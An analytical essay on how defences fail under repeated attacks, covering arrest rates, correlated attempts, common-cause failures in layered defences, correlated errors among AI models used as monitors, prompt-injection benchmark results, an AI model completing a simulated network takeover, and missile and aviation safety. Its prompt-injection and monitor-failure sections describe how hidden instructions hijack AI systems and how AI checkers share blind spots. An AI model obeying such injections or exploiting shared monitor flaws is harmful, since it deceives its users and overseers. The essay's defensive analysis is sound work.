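Attackers arrested after a failed attempt cannot try again. Let c be the chance that a failed attempt leads to arrest, and s the chance that an attacker ever succeeds.

1. The first attempt succeeds with probability p.
2. It fails, and the attacker stays free, with probability (1 − p)(1 − c).
3. An attacker who is still free is back where they started, again with a chance s of ever succeeding. So s = p + (1 − p)(1 − c)s.
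4. Solving for s gives

s = p/(p + c − pc)

With a p of 0.001 and a c of 10%, s is about 1%, however long the attacker is willing to continue. Without any arrests, an attacker who never gave up would eventually succeed. The table shows other values of c. Its last column gives the highest p that keeps the total risk from 1,000 such attackers within a 1% failure budget.

| Chance of arrest after a failure (c) | Chance of ever succeeding, p = 0.001 | Average attempts per attacker, p = 0.001 | Tolerable p for 1,000 attackers |
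|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1,000 | None above zero |
| 1% | 9.1% | 91 | 10^-7 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 9.9 | 10^-6 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 2 | 5 × 10^-6 |
| 100% | 0.1% | 1 | 10^-5 |

When p is much smaller than c, each attacker makes about 1/c attempts, so N is roughly the number of attackers divided by c. A defender then needs to know how many attackers there are, including new ones who appear later, but not how persistent they are or how long each remains dangerous. Arrests after failed attempts cannot reduce N below the number of attackers, because each attacker makes at least one attempt.

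Aum's record suggests that its c was low. Before Matsumoto, the group had made at least 33 failed attempts without anyone being arrested for them. If c had been 10%, the chance of such a run would have been about 3%. We can't infer c for other groups from this, since people study Aum precisely because it stayed free long enough to kill. The record does show that c depends on somebody noticing the failure, because a harmless release that nobody detects does almost nothing to stop the attacker from trying again.

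The formula also assumes that an arrest removes the whole attacker. When the attacker is a group, arresting a few members may only delay it, as in 1990. The threat of arrest can even bring an attack forward. Danzig and colleagues think the coming raid triggered the subway attack, but that police pressure also made it much less deadly. Aum had destroyed its stock of sarin that winter for fear of discovery, and it attacked with an impure replacement made in a hurry.

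### Attackers who expect to fail

An attacker facing a p of 0.001 and a c of 10% has a 99% chance of going to prison without ever succeeding, and many people would not try at those odds. Suppose that 1,000 people have the means and the motive, but 900 of them would attack only if their chance of ever succeeding was above 5%. At a c of 1%, all 1,000 try and about 91 succeed. At a c of 10%, only the other 100 try and about one is expected to succeed, so a tenfold increase in c cuts the number of successes more than ninetyfold.

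This is different from deterrence by punishment, which Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would ignore. People willing to die for a goal may still not want to die for nothing. But the remaining 100 in the example have a 63% chance of at least one success between them, far over a 1% budget if the harm is irreversible.

Aum offers some evidence on both kinds of deterrence. Danzig and colleagues found no sign that fear of punishment weakened its commitment to these weapons. Repeated failure did have an effect. By August 1993 Asahara was losing interest in biological weapons, and Bleek reports that he came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. But he turned to chemical weapons instead of giving up. Low odds of success against one target or with one weapon may therefore lead attackers to try another, and a defender who counts only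 the attempts that stop will overstate the benefit.

Deterrence depends on the chance of success that attackers perceive, which may be far from the real one. Aum kept releasing material for months because it could not tell that the material was harmless. A defence that works in secret can keep the real chance of success, p, low, but it will not discourage anyone from trying.

### Attackers that can be copied

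Capture limits N because a person in prison cannot try again and cannot be in two places at once. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, can run as many copies at once, and somebody may be able to start another when one is shut down. So c applies to AI agents only if a failed attempt leads defenders to the person running them or lets defenders cut off every copy. A company can do this with agents on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that other people have downloaded.

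One person can also run many copies at once, so hundreds of attempts could happen before anyone is arrested for the first. Suppose someone launches 700 attempts at once, each with a p of 0.001, and the police have a 10% chance of catching them after each failed batch. The probability that at least one attempt in a batch succeeds is 1 − 0.999^700, or about 50%. Replacing p with 50% in the capture formula gives a 91% chance of eventual success, compared with 1% for someone who makes one attempt at a time. Even if arrest after the first batch were certain, the chance of success would still be 50%, because all 700 attempts would already have been made.

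These figures hold only if the 700 attempts are independent. If they all succeeded or failed together, the chance of eventual success would be 1%, the same as for a single attempt.

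## Whether attempts and layers fail independently

Seven hundred copies of an AI agent are much more dangerous than one only if they behave differently enough for some to succeed where others fail, so similarity between attempts helps the defender. Similarity between layers of defence helps the attacker, because several layers are much better than one only if attacks that beat one layer usually fail against the next.

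### Copies of one attack

A thousand perfect copies of one attack count as a single attempt, but real attempts usually fall between perfect copies and full independence. If a thousand attempts consist of ten techniques with a hundred copies of each, and each technique has a 0.1% chance of working, the chance of a breach is about 1%. With a hundred techniques, it is 9.5%. A defender facing mostly copied attacks should therefore count techniques, because counting attempts would greatly exaggerate the danger.

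Lohn (2019) describes partial similarity with a single number, g. If the earlier attempts have failed, the next is g times as likely to fail as it would be if it were independent. The chance that all N attempts fail is then

g^(N−1) × (1 − p)^N

When g is 1, the attempts are independent. If p is 0.001, g can be at most about 1.001, at which point all attempts have the same outcome. At 1.0005, halfway between these values, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 39%, compared with 63% for independent attempts. Such a small change in g matters because the formula multiplies by g 999 times.

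### Unknown defences and unequal attackers

Uncertainty about how good a defence is has a similar effect to copying. Suppose a defence has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that lets through one attempt in ten, and that otherwise nothing can get through. The average p is 0.001, but the chance that any of 1,000 attempts succeeds is only 1%, because none can succeed without the flaw.

The result is very different if the defence is the same for everyone but the attackers differ in ability. If one attacker in a thousand is certain to succeed and the others have no chance, the average p is again 0.001, but a breach is certain once all thousand have tried. The table applies the same spreads of p to both situations. The average is 0.001 in every row, and p is zero in any case not listed in that row.

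| Spread of p | Chance of a breach, one unknown p shared by 1,000 attempts | Chance of a breach, 1,000 attackers who each have their own p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 in every case | 63% | 63% |
| 0.002 in half of cases | 43% | 63% |
| 0.01 in one case in 10 | 10% | 63% |
| 0.1 in one case in 100 | 1% | 65% |
| 1 in one case in 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |

When every attempt has the same unknown chance p of succeeding, only one of the possible values of p is real, so we average the defence's chances of survival across them. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2%, the defence is certain to survive 1,000 attempts in the first case and has a 13.5% chance in the second. The average is 57%, compared with 37% if p is exactly 0.1%. When attackers differ in their chances of success, the defence must stop all of them, so we multiply their chances of failing. Two attackers who each have a 0.1% chance of success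 will both fail with probability 99.8001%. If one has no chance and the other has a 0.2% chance, that probability is only slightly lower, at 99.8%. Differences between attackers matter much more when a few of them are very likely to succeed.

Sotos overlooks this distinction when he treats his survival estimates as the best case for a given average P. His example of a single entity certain to use its weapon changes both the average and the spread, because one such entity among his 179,765 authors would raise the average P to more than fifty times the one in ten million he assumes.

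We can keep the average P at one in ten million and vary only how it is distributed. If one author in ten has a P of one in a million and the rest have zero, the chance that civilisation ends within a century stays at 83%. If instead there is a 10% chance that every author has a P of one in a million, and otherwise they all have zero, that chance falls to 10%. Much of our uncertainty about P is shared across authors in this way, so his estimates are not a best case.

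A shared p also makes failed attempts informative. In the example with a 1% chance of a flaw, 50 failures in a row would lower the chance that the next attempt succeeds from one in 1,000 to about five in a million, because they are good evidence that the flaw isn't there, even though the defence itself has not improved. When the harm is irreversible, this evidence comes too late to help much, since nearly all of the 1% risk falls within those first 50 attempts. The evidence also applies only to the kind of attack already tried. If attackers find a new technique every year, each with its own independent 1% chance of working, the chance of a breach within a century is back at 63%.

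### Why repeated tries by AI models follow a power law

Experiments in which AI models attempt the same tasks many times show how much it matters that the chance of success varies between tasks. If a task has a success chance of p, the probability that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But researchers who averaged over many tasks found that the probability of failure falls much more slowly, roughly as k^(−b) for some constant b.

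*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains the discrepancy. It re-examines data on 128 mathematical problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers repeatedly tried to make AI models answer. For each problem or request, the chance of every attempt failing fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. But a single attempt was much more likely to succeed on some tasks than on others, and a few tasks took a very large number of attempts. These hard tasks make up a growing share of the remaining failures, so the average failure rate falls more and more slowly.

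A simple case shows how this produces a power law. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the tasks, the share still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% of the tasks unsolved, 99 leave 1%, and 999 leave 0.1%. If p were 0.5 for every task, ten attempts would be enough to leave about 0.1% unsolved.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the share of tasks with a success chance near p is proportional to p^(b−1) as p approaches zero. They also explain why Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, is an exception. It answered every harmful request within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the average, and its failures accumulated faster than a power law.

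The same mathematics applies to defences that vary in quality. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1% across many organisations, about 10% are still secure after 1,000 independent attempts on each, and 1% after 10,000. If every organisation had the average p of 0.5%, only 0.7% would survive 1,000 attempts, and practically none would survive 10,000.

Variation between defences helps an organisation that cares only about itself and does not know its own p. It helps much less if a breach at any one organisation would do irreversible harm to everybody, as the theft of a dangerous pathogen might. If ten such organisations each have an independent 10% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts, the chance that all ten survive is one in ten billion.

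### How a shared flaw limits layered defences

Lohn uses a second number, f, for dependence between layers. Once one layer has failed, each further layer is f times as likely to fail as usual, so the whole defence fails with probability p = f^(n−1) × q^n instead of q^n. If q is 1% and f is 5, an attack that has beaten one layer has a 5% chance of beating the next, so each additional layer still reduces p twentyfold.

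Reliability engineers usually make a more pessimistic assumption about common-cause failures. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides, describe the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's failures into an independent part and a shared part, β, and assumes that a shared failure disables every component at once. Applied to n layers, this gives approximately

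p = βq + [(1 − β)q]^n

If three layers each fail 1% of the time and fail independently, the probability p that an attempt gets past all three is one in a million. If 5% of each layer's failures are shared by all three, p is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 × 10^-4, plus a negligible independent part. With a 1% failure budget, the defence can then withstand about 20 attempts instead of about 10,000.

| Layers, each with q = 1% | p if independent | p with Lohn's f = 5 | p with β = 5% |
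|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-2 | 10^-2 | 10^-2 |
| 2 | 10^-4 | 5 × 10^-4 | 5.9 × 10^-4 |
| 3 | 10^-6 | 2.5 × 10^-5 | 5.0 × 10^-4 |
| 5 | 10^-10 | 6 × 10^-8 | 5.0 × 10^-4 |
| 10 | 10^-20 | 2 × 10^-14 | 5.0 × 10^-4 |

The two forms of dependence give almost the same p with two layers, but with ten layers their values differ by a factor of more than ten billion. In the beta-factor model, layers after the third barely reduce p, whereas halving β would halve it. A defender who has only tested layers in pairs could easily misjudge how much a tenth layer would add.

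Lohn finds that dependence between attackers has a much larger effect than dependence between layers, and regards this as good news for defenders. But f and g have very different ranges. When q is 1%, f can reach 100, while g cannot exceed 1.000001 when p is one in a million. It is more informative to compare the extremes, as the next table does for three layers with a q of 1% against 1,000 attempts.

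| Chance of at least one breach | Attempts independent | Attempts identical |
|---|---|---|
| Layers independent | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Layers identical | 99.996% | 1% |

If both the attempts and the layers are identical, the chance of a breach is ten times higher than if both are independent. In this example, similar layers raise the chance of a breach more than similar attempts lower it.

### How large the shared part is

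Rausand and Lundteigen trace a common-cause failure to a root cause, such as a design error, and a *coupling factor*, which exposes several components to that cause. Coupling factors include having the same software, maintenance staff, procedures or location. Engineers can therefore reduce β by separating the components or making them different. But a more varied system is more complicated, so people may make more mistakes when maintaining it.

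The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions for estimating β. The answers give values of 0.5% to 5% for the part of a safety system that makes decisions, and 1% to 10% for its sensors and the devices that act on those decisions. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, critics find many of the questions ambiguous and the scores somewhat arbitrary.

Nuclear power provides better data. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report 405 common-cause events at American plants between 1997 and 2020. They classify 69 as complete, meaning the whole group of components failed. Taken at face value, this makes it too pessimistic to assume that a shared failure always disables everything. If only one shared failure in six disabled all three layers in the example, p would be about 9 × 10^-5, still roughly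 90 times the figure for independent layers.

The proportion of failures that are shared also varies with the cause. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues estimate that about 1.1% of all failures disable two pumps, compared with 3.5% of those with an environmental cause, such as debris or extreme temperature. They also report that common-cause events fell from 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about three a year in 2017–2020. The rate of shared failures among backups is therefore not fixed, although β becomes harder to estimate as these failures become rarer.

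These values are probably too low for a defence against deliberate attack. Pump faults arise without intent, but an attacker has every reason to look for one that would also disable the backup. If 5% of the ways to beat a layer also beat the others, attackers who learn which ones they are will use them far more than 5% of the time.

### Flaws that last

Rausand and Lundteigen also distinguish a sudden shock that disables several components at once from a stress that wears them down over time. When the threat is an attacker, how long a shared weakness lasts matters a great deal.

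Suppose each attempt against a defence has a 5 × 10^-4 chance of meeting a shared failure. If these failures are momentary, such as a guard and a camera operator happening to look away together, the attempts are independent. A thousand attempts then have a 39% chance of at least one success, and the average number of successes is 0.5. Suppose instead that the defence has a 5% chance of having a lasting flaw, and that each attempt has a 1% chance of discovering the flaw if it exists. The first attempt is as likely to succeed as before, but the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts falls to 5%, because the flaw usually doesn't exist.

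But anyone who discovers the flaw can use it again or tell others. Discovery takes about a hundred attempts on average, and the remaining 900 or so then succeed. Allowing for the 95% chance of no flaw, the average number of successes is about 45, compared with 0.5 for momentary failures. The lasting flaw is therefore about ninety times as bad if people can repair the harm, or if each success does separate irreversible harm, such as a death at each of many hospitals that use the same software. A lasting flaw is less dangerous than momentary failures only if the first success does all the harm and the chance per attempt is the same.

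The chance that attackers find a flaw usually depends on how long it stays open, because a longer-lived flaw is exposed to more attempts. Suppose a software update opens a way through every layer, attackers make 100 attempts a year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of finding it. The chance that an attacker finds it before the defenders close it is about 0.3% if they take a day and 63% if they take a year.

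Flaws that last also let an attacker break layers one at a time. If an attacker must get through three independent layers in the same attempt, and each has a q of 1%, success takes about a million attempts on average. If each broken layer stays broken, as in Lohn's 2025 model of attackers who learn, it takes about 300. The layers still fail independently, but the defence loses most of the benefit of having several because they no longer have to fail at the same time.

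### Whether AI models make the same mistakes

Defenders may increasingly use AI models as layers, for example by having one model screen requests and another check the first one's decisions. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the *component sharing hypothesis*, which holds that systems built on the same underlying model or trained on the same data tend to fail in the same cases. Several recent studies have looked for such shared failures, but none tested security tasks.

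*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

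A defender needs to know how often the second layer fails when the first one has, and agreement on a wrong answer does not quite measure that. Kim and colleagues come closer in a simulation of hiring, where each of 20 firms uses an AI model to rank the same applicants and interviews the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked one of the models at random, about 20% got none. If we treat each firm as a layer that fails three-quarters of the time, all 20 layers fail together more than sixty times as often as independence predicts. Part of the excess is because some firms would have picked the same model.

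They also tested models as judges of other models' answers. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it too. An AI checker would similarly overlook errors it shares with the system it checks.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. If three forecasters' errors are equally large and have a correlation of r, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging those of 3/(1 + 2r) independent forecasters. With an r of 0.77, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones.

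This correlation probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro measures an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no bias and the questions were impossible to predict.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, make a related criticism of the whole field, that two models may fail together just because some questions are hard. When they reanalysed the leaderboard data with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty, most of the apparent similarity disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But this correction can also hide real similarity. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlations looked like noise, because the analysis attributed every shared mistake to question difficulty.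 The similarity became visible as they added more varied models. They also prove that any pattern of shared failures can be explained as independent failures that depend on some hidden factor, so we cannot determine from the data alone which explanation is right.

Layers can fail together because they share a flaw or because some attacks are hard for any layer to stop, and either cause weakens the defence. Suppose that the layers share no flaw, but 1% of attacks are hard to stop and beat each layer 90% of the time, while the rest beat each layer 0.1% of the time. The average q is about 1%, so multiplying the averages for three layers gives one in a million. The actual chance that an attack beats all three is 0.01 × 0.9³, or about 0.7%, which is more than 7,000 times as high. The cause matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If the layers share a flaw because of their training, a differently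 trained model may help. If the attack is hard for any model to recognise, the defender needs a layer that doesn't have to recognise it, such as a limit on what anybody can do without a second person's approval.

### Varied attacks and uniform defences

If AI makes attacks more varied, as Lohn expects, and defenders build all their layers on the same few models, both changes favour the attacker. In the example with three layers and 1,000 attempts, a breach was almost certain when the attempts were independent and the layers were identical.

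However, the increase in variety may be small. Lohn argues that an increase is possible but does not measure it, and attackers may rely on the same few models as defenders. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research which found that code written by a language model varied less than the code it had learned from, and that changing the instructions or the randomness of the output did not solve this. A thousand attempts by one model may therefore be equivalent to far fewer than a thousand independent ones.

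Defences do not have to be similar. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so defenders could choose models for their disagreements as well as their accuracy. They would need to do so deliberately, because the findings of Kim and colleagues suggest that the models' errors will become more alike if each defender picks the most accurate model available. These studies used models older than today's, and nobody has yet shown whether that trend has continued.

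Even a large difference in variety may not be enough if the attacker can practise. Someone who can download the model used in a defence can try thousands of attacks on their own copy and use only those that work. The defender would then see one attempt, with p close to 1, and would have no chance to catch the attacker during the failed attempts.

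## What failure rates real defences reach, and how they can be shown

To keep the chance of any failure across all attempts to 1%, a defence against irreversible harm needs a per-attempt failure rate (p) of about one in 100,000 for a thousand independent attempts, and one in 100 million for a million. Few defences against deliberate attack have a measured p, though AI developers have begun to publish some and missile defence has a short test record. Engineers design aircraft and nuclear weapons to targets this strict, but only for accidents. Showing that a defence meets such a target may be harder than building one that does.

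### Resistance to prompt injection

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides hostile instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. The attack succeeds if the system follows the instructions. Developers test for this by giving an attacker several attempts and recording how often at least one works.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results at 1, 10 and 100 attempts for a model from the AI company Anthropic. In this benchmark, run by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes more recent figures for two later models at 1 and 15 attempts. VentureBeat reports a test of Opus 4.6 that continued to 200 attempts. The table compares these results with the independence formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N.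 The last column shows how many independent attempts would have produced the measured result.

| Model and test | Success at 1 attempt | Attempts | Measured success | Success if independent | Equivalent independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 8.5 |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% | 21 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | almost 100% | 8 |
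| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% | 11 |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% | 10 |

The formula's estimate is nearly right for ten attempts but far too high for a hundred. A likely reason is that some test scenarios are much harder to attack than others, the same pattern that Schaeffer and colleagues found behind their power laws. Extrapolating from the single-attempt rate would therefore overestimate the risk from a persistent attacker, though a 63% chance of a breach is still very high.

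The benchmark changed between the tests of Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, so the fall from 4.7% to 0.2% does not mean that models became more than twenty times as resistant. According to TechFeed, the new benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios and replaced the old one because Anthropic's models had almost reached the best possible score. On the new benchmark, the rate fell by a factor of 2.5 between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was much less resistant, with attackers succeeding 20% of the time within 15 attempts.

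A single model can also have very different failure rates in different settings. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.8 let through 0.5% of single attempts on the benchmark but 7.03% in a coding test against an attacker that adapted its attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-5.6 Sol a failure rate of about 0.05% when the attack came directly from a user and 3.77% when it was hidden in other material. According to the article, neither figure is the probability of a breach in real use, which depends on what attackers try and what the system can access.

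Even the best of these rates is far too high for irreversible harm. At 0.2% per attempt, five attempts use up a 1% failure budget. Withstanding a thousand independent attempts within that budget would require a rate 200 times lower. If every new model cut the rate by the same factor of 2.5, reaching that level would take six more models, and withstanding a million attempts would take fourteen. These estimates assume that attackers don't improve in the meantime, which seems unlikely.

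Extra layers might reach a tolerable failure rate sooner. In the coding test, additional safeguards reduced the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, so they let through about 30% of the attacks that beat the model. Seven more layers this effective would bring p below one in 100,000, provided that each still stopped 70% of the attacks that got past all the others. That condition would be hard to meet because the safeguards may share a flaw.

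A 0.2% failure rate may be very good when the harm is recoverable. At that rate, the repair team in the earlier example, which faced 10,000 attempts a day, would use only 16% of its capacity.

Resistance to injection has continued to improve since Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model to date on the external injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. But in tests without the safeguards that Anthropic normally adds, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often of the models compared. A single robustness score would hide this difference, which matters because an attacker who can either ask openly or hide an instruction will use whichever works better.

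### A network attack with no defenders

Repeated attempts can also make an unreliable attacker dangerous. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 steps.

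If each run has a 30% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in five runs is 83%. But ten attempts are too few to be confident in the 30%. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 7% to 65%, which puts the chance of at least one success in five runs anywhere from 29% to over 99%.

The network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for triggering alerts. AISI therefore concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The 30% is a measure of an attacker's skill on an easy target, so it should not be used as p for a real defence.

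Detection could make a large difference because the attack has many steps. Suppose the model still had a 30% chance of completing all 32 steps if left alone, but defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. It would have a 19% chance of avoiding detection at every step, so its chance of success would be about 6% per run, and its chance of succeeding at least once in five runs would be about 26%. With a 10% chance of detection at each step, those chances of success would fall to about 1% and 5%. Lohn's delay strategy relies on the same effect. But real attackers would adapt, for instance by taking fewer steps or avoiding those most likely to raise an alarm.

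The attackers' abilities changed within weeks. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes a May update in which AISI reported that a newer version of the same model completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, in 3 of 10, which no model had done before. Two samples of ten are too small to show precisely how much the model improved, but a defender who had measured p in April had good reason to measure it again in May. The Decoder reports that AISI is building harder tests with active defences, which would be more informative about p.

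### Missile defence and shared detection

Defence against nuclear missiles is one of the oldest cases in which people have calculated how many layers are needed to prevent irreversible harm. The layers are interceptors fired at the same warhead. Dean Wilkening's *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (1999) distinguishes two ways they can fail.

An interceptor can miss, and if misses are independent, firing more interceptors helps. But first the defence has to detect the warhead, track it and tell it apart from decoys and debris. If that fails, every interceptor fails with it. Let T be the chance that detection, tracking and identification all work, k the chance that one interceptor then destroys the warhead, and n the number of interceptors fired at it. The chance that the warhead gets through is

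p = 1 − T × [1 − (1 − k)^n]

As n grows, (1 − k)^n shrinks towards zero, and p approaches 1 − T. If T is 95%, the defence will let through at least 5% of warheads however many interceptors it fires. The beta factor sets a similar lower limit on the failure rate of backup components.

The next table uses a k of 60% to show how large the effect is.

| Interceptors per warhead | One warhead gets through, T = 100% | At least one of ten gets through, T = 100% | One warhead gets through, T = 95% | At least one of ten gets through, T = 95% |
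|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99% | 43% | over 99% |
| 2 | 16% | 83% | 20% | 90% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 23% | 7.4% | 54% |
| 8 | 0.07% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 41% |

Firing eight interceptors instead of four at each of ten warheads reduces the chance that at least one gets through from 23% to 0.7%, provided every warhead is detected. If each warhead has only a 95% chance of being detected, eight interceptors per warhead leave a 41% chance that at least one city is hit, and unlimited interceptors would only reduce that to 40%.

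These figures assume that detection succeeds or fails separately for each warhead. If it instead succeeds or fails for the whole attack at once, because one broken radar or one type of decoy can defeat it, the chance that at least one of the ten warheads gets through is only about 5.6%, but in nearly all of those cases all ten do. This kind of shared failure may be worse for a country that could survive losing one city but not ten.

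The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California intended to destroy long-range missiles in space. The system has succeeded in a little over half of about twenty intercept tests since 1999. With so few tests, the true success rate could be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. The tests also tend to overstate how well the defence would work in a real attack, because its operators know roughly when the target will arrive and what it will look like, while an attacker would try to surprise them.

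In *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), an American Physical Society panel considered defence against a small number of relatively unsophisticated North Korean missiles, which is much easier than defence against a large Russian attack. The panel still concluded that few of the main challenges had been solved, and that many of the hard ones would probably remain unsolved for at least the 15 years it considered. Telling warheads from decoys is among the hardest. In Wilkening's terms, the difficulty lies mainly in T, so buying more interceptors does little to help.

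Missile defence can still be worth having. A defence that stops half of a small attack would save many lives, and an attacker who cannot be sure of success may be less likely to try. But after decades of work by a wealthy state, its measured failure rate under favourable conditions is in the tens of per cent, far above one in 100,000.

### Aircraft and nuclear weapons

American and European regulators expect each potentially catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. They derived this limit from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. About a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of 10^-7 per hour for all such faults combined. Regulators assumed that an aircraft might have about a hundred potentially catastrophic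 faults and divided the limit equally among them.

This failure budget is calculated the same way as B/N. An aircraft that flies 60,000 hours in its life would have at most a 0.6% chance of losing everyone on board to a fault in its systems. A fleet that flies 50 million hours a year could have up to five such accidents a year and still meet the target, and air travel continues even though each accident is irreversible for its victims.

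American nuclear weapons have had comparable criteria since 1968, known as the Walske criteria after the defence official Carl Walske. The chance of an accidental nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident in abnormal conditions such as a fire or a plane crash. For 5,000 warheads, the total chance under the first limit is at most five in a million. A hundred accidents at the second limit would add at most one in 10,000.

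Engineers can meet targets like these by estimating how often each part fails, keeping the parts separate, and multiplying the probabilities, so they do not have to observe the whole system failing. If two parts fail independently, each on one flight in 32,000, both fail on about one flight in a billion. American and European rules also aim to prevent any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

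An adversary undermines this calculation. Two locks that would fail together by accident once in a billion openings will fail together every time against someone who has both keys. The Walske limits apply only when nobody has supplied the signals that arm the weapon, so preventing deliberate unauthorised use requires separate controls. Aviation and nuclear safety therefore show that people can design for extremely low accident rates, but they provide little evidence that anyone can achieve the same rates against intelligent opponents.

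### How many clean tests are needed

Suppose that testers make n independent attempts against a defence and all of them fail. The defence's p might be zero, or it might be above zero and the testers were unlucky. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, we set this equal to 5%:

1. (1 − p)^n = 0.05
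2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n

After n failed attacks, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3/n. If one of the n attacks succeeds, the bound is about 4.7/n. Repairing the flaw that attack revealed creates a new defence, so strictly speaking the count of tests starts again.

The table shows how many tests with no failures are needed to show that a defence meets a 1% budget, and how long they would take at 1,000 tests per second.

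| Attempts to withstand | Tolerable p | Clean tests needed | Time at 1,000 tests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-5 | 300,000 | 5 minutes |
| 1 million | 10^-8 | 300 million | 3.5 days |
| 1 billion | 10^-11 | 300 billion | 9.5 years |

Testers always need to run about 300 times as many attempts as the defence will have to withstand. Even this standard is lenient for irreversible harm, because a defence with a true failure rate of 3/n, where n is the number of tests, has a one in twenty chance of passing them all. Reducing that chance to one in a thousand would take 2.3 times as many tests.

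Published tests are much smaller. Anthropic found no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, a result The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Treating each scenario as one independent test gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the failure rate. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of a breach within about 30 attempts. The result is an improvement, but it is compatible with a failure rate thousands of times higher than the tolerable one for a thousand attempts. Resisting all 1,130 attacks in the newer Gray Swan benchmark would only show that a model's failure rate was below about 0.3%.

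Two papers from 1993 explained why very low failure rates are difficult to demonstrate for software. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considered systems that must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running at once would still need more than three centuries.

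Testing the parts of a defence separately, as aircraft engineers do, takes far fewer tests than testing them together, but it works only if the parts fail independently. Showing that each of two parts fails less than once in 32,000 uses takes about 95,000 tests per part without a failure, compared with three billion for the pair. Butler and Finelli pointed out that nobody can assume independence for several versions of the same software, and that measuring it precisely enough would take as many tests as separate testing was supposed to save. The argument applies equally to defences built from several AI models, whose errors are often similar.

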